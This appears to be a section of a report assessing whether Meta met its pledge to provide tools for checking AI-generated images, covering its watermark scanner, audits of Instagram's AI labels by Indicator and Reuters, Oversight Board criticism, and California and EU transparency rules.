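Instagram's help page shows that the upload detector was working by June 2024, but outsiders could test a file only by posting it and seeing whether a label appeared. Even a label would not have shown that Meta's generator made the file.

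Meta released its research watermarks with code for reading them. When it released Video Seal, it also re-released two other methods, Watermark Anything and AudioSeal, under a permissive licence, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta unveils tool to watermark AI-generated videos* (2024). Meta now calls this family of methods Meta Seal, and it covers audio, images, video and text. A developer can mark a file with one of these methods and read the mark back, but could not use that method to check a picture from Meta AI unless Meta AI had used it to mark the picture.

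The public service came much later. Dataconomy reported that in March 2026 the account TestingCatalog spotted an "AI Detector" item in Meta AI, but selecting it led to a broken link.

### How the other companies earned the point

Customers could already use Amazon's API to check images from its Titan generator. Amazon said an update for its newer Nova models was rolling out, so part of its evidence concerned unfinished work too.

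Microsoft relied on Content Credentials Verify, a tool for inspecting the signed records of images that DALL-E makes through Microsoft's Azure service. The tool meets the criterion when a record is present.

Stability AI's point is the best precedent for scoring Meta leniently. The researchers awarded it because Stability AI had built Content Credentials into its API, and they did not name a checking tool. Presumably they reasoned that anyone could read the credentials with a public tool such as Adobe's. That reasoning doesn't apply to Meta, because there is no evidence that its generator attached Content Credentials in 2024.

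The researchers should have given Meta 0 on this indicator, even though Meta probably had an internal tool for reading the invisible watermark in its AI images. It would be odd to add a watermark without being able to read it, and the criterion doesn't require a public tool. This is Meta's best defence, but the assessment gives credit for what companies document, and the evidence the researchers cited documents something else.

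### The public scanner of July 2026

Meta released a checking tool almost three years after making the pledge. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), published on 7 July, announced a new image generator, an invisible watermark called Content Seal and a preview of a tool that detects the watermark. Meta said that the watermark survives cropping, compression, resizing and screenshots, and that Muse Image pictures made in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai carry it. The generator was also available in Instagram Stories and WhatsApp, but Meta did not say whether pictures made there carry the watermark.

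According to EBU Spotlight (2026), the scanner accepts images, audio and videos of up to 50 MB, and users can paste a public web address instead of uploading a file. It looks for Meta's own watermark, so a negative result doesn't show that a picture is genuine. The picture may have come from another company's generator, or from Meta's and since lost its watermark.

Reuters tested the second possibility in the week of the launch. It generated 40 images with Muse Image, and the scanner verified all of them. Reuters then cropped the images to between a third and a half of their original size, and the scanner failed to verify 22 of them (55%), as GDN Online reported. With so few images, the true failure rate for such crops could plausibly be from 40% to 70%.

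Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that the watermark was designed to survive common edits, but that heavy cropping could remove it. These were heavy crops, but people often make similar ones. For example, cropping a widescreen picture to fill an upright phone screen keeps only about 32% of it. Meta had listed cropping among the changes that Content Seal survives, without mentioning a limit.

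Content Seal will be harder for outsiders to study than Meta's earlier watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues downloaded Pixel Seal's code and set their own detection threshold. Content Seal is proprietary, as OODA Loop's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video* points out, so researchers cannot do the same and have to rely on the results from Meta's scanner.

Public detectors are still uncommon and unreliable across the industry. In August 2026, the newsletter Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS tested the tools of 13 companies, including Meta. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the others had a detector that recognised every image from the company's own generator.

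The detectors also work separately. OpenAI has adopted Google's SynthID watermark, but OpenAI's detector recognises only OpenAI's content, and Meta uses its own watermark. A journalist with a picture of unknown origin may have to try several companies' detectors.

### Counting labels on Instagram

A scanner helps people who already suspect that a picture is AI-generated. Everyone else depends on the label in the feed, and two audits by Indicator tested how often that label appears.

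In the first test, in autumn 2025, Indicator spent three weeks publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Meta and Google regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Meta would not comment on the record. In background information, Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and described AI labelling as a work in progress.

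For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or 14%, the lowest share of the five. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram was the only platform that had not raised its share since the first audit.

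The explanation may be where each company stores the value that identifies a picture as AI-made. OpenAI and Google put it inside a C2PA record, while Meta AI writes it into the ordinary IPTC field. IPTC concluded from the audit's results that Instagram seemed to read the IPTC field but not C2PA. If so, Instagram would have missed the signals in OpenAI's and Google's files even when they were intact. This is embarrassing for Meta, a member of the C2PA steering committee, and conflicts with the 2024 announcement that Meta was using Content Credentials for its labels.

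Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, had suggested another explanation during the first audit. He said many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users. Instagram users see no label in either case.

IPTC reports that Instagram recognised only "some" of the images made with Meta's own tools. If those tools made a third of the 105 files, Instagram missed more than half of them even if all 15 labels went to those files. These should have been the easiest files to label, since Meta's tools write the IPTC field that Instagram reads. The device used for the upload also affected the results, so some files may have lost their metadata during upload.

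LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognise Meta's images. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images and videos from meta.ai, and IPTC inferred that these platforms were not checking the ordinary metadata field. Pinterest read both kinds of metadata and labelled Meta's images. IPTC recommends that generators write both. Doing so would have given Meta's images a better chance of being recognised on platforms such as LinkedIn, which recognised everything from Google and OpenAI.

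The pledge covers content from Meta's own systems, so Meta doesn't break it by leaving a picture from Google's AI unlabelled. But Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for checking tools on the basis of a system designed to find other companies' markers "at scale". In the March audit, Instagram labelled about one in seven files.

The audit was also easier than real life in one respect, because all the files came from large companies that had promised to mark their output, while many deceptive pictures come from generators that add no signal. But the 14% figure depends on Indicator's mix of files, and the audit did not include Facebook or Threads.

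### Pressure from the Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board had reached a similar conclusion before either audit. In June 2025 it ruled that Meta's enforcement of its manipulated media policy was "inconsistent", as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The Board wanted Meta to prioritise investing in technology to identify and label manipulated audio and video at scale.

The Board repeated its criticism in March 2026, writing that Meta "must do more to address the proliferation of deceptive AI-generated content", as quoted in EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*. Two months later Instagram introduced the optional label for AI creators, which did little to meet the Board's concern because people who post deceptive content are the least likely to use it.

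The rules Meta announced on 2 December 2026 go further. Besides limiting the reach of unlabelled realistic content, Instagram will warn people as they post if it detects a watermark or another sign of AI, according to InternetUA's *Facebook та Instagram каратимуть за прихований ШІ* (2026). This could catch files that the old system missed, depending on which watermarks Instagram can read. Meta will also introduce a label for photographs taken with a camera, starting with those taken inside the app. If that label becomes common, viewers will have some evidence that a picture is real beyond the absence of an AI label.

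The rules are only days old, so it is too early to know whether Instagram labels more than it did in March.

### What California and the EU now require

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that its March results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". He has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The pledge is no longer the only rule that applies to Meta, because California's act and Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now cover many of the same practices.

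| | White House pledge | California AI Transparency Act | EU AI Act, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2023, voluntary | 2 August 2026; amended 30 September 2026 | 2 August 2026; all providers must make their output detectable by 2 December 2026 |
| Marking | Provenance, watermarking or both | Hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, where technically feasible | Machine-readable marking of AI output |
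| What the mark identifies | The service or model | The provider, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier | That AI made or altered the content |
| Checking tool | Tools or APIs, not necessarily public | Free public tool | Promised by the 82 companies that signed the relevant section of a code of practice |

California's law describes the checking tool in far more detail than the pledge does. Users must be able to upload a file or give its web address, and the tool must show them the provenance data it finds. Users must also be able to use the tool without visiting the company's website, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. The September amendment lets companies use a qualifying tool from someone else. It also exempts content whose only AI alteration is a "minor modification" such as cropping or a change of colour.

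Meta previewed its scanner 26 days before the California act took effect. The timing suggests that Meta released the tool more because of the approaching deadline than because of its pledge, although other companies were launching detectors too. The scanner accepts files and web addresses, as the law requires.

It is less clear whether the marks in Meta's images comply. The IPTC value doesn't meet California's requirements because it doesn't name Meta, the model or the time. A watermark could be enough, since the law allows the hidden disclosure to link to a permanent web page with those details. But Meta's launch post describes Content Seal only as "a hidden provenance signal". California also requires the disclosure to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. Meta would have trouble arguing that a watermark meets that standard if an ordinary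 crop often removes it.

The EU's requirement looks easier to meet for images, because both the IPTC field and Content Seal indicate that AI was involved. Meta announced its new labelling rules on the day of the EU's December deadline, but those rules mainly cover what users must disclose when they post. Article 50 also requires AI companies to mark what their systems generate.

A 2025 amendment to California law also requires large online platforms, from 1 January 2027, to check the content they distribute for standard provenance data and tell users when that data shows that AI made or substantially altered the content. If Instagram still ignores C2PA records, as IPTC inferred in March, it will have to start reading them.
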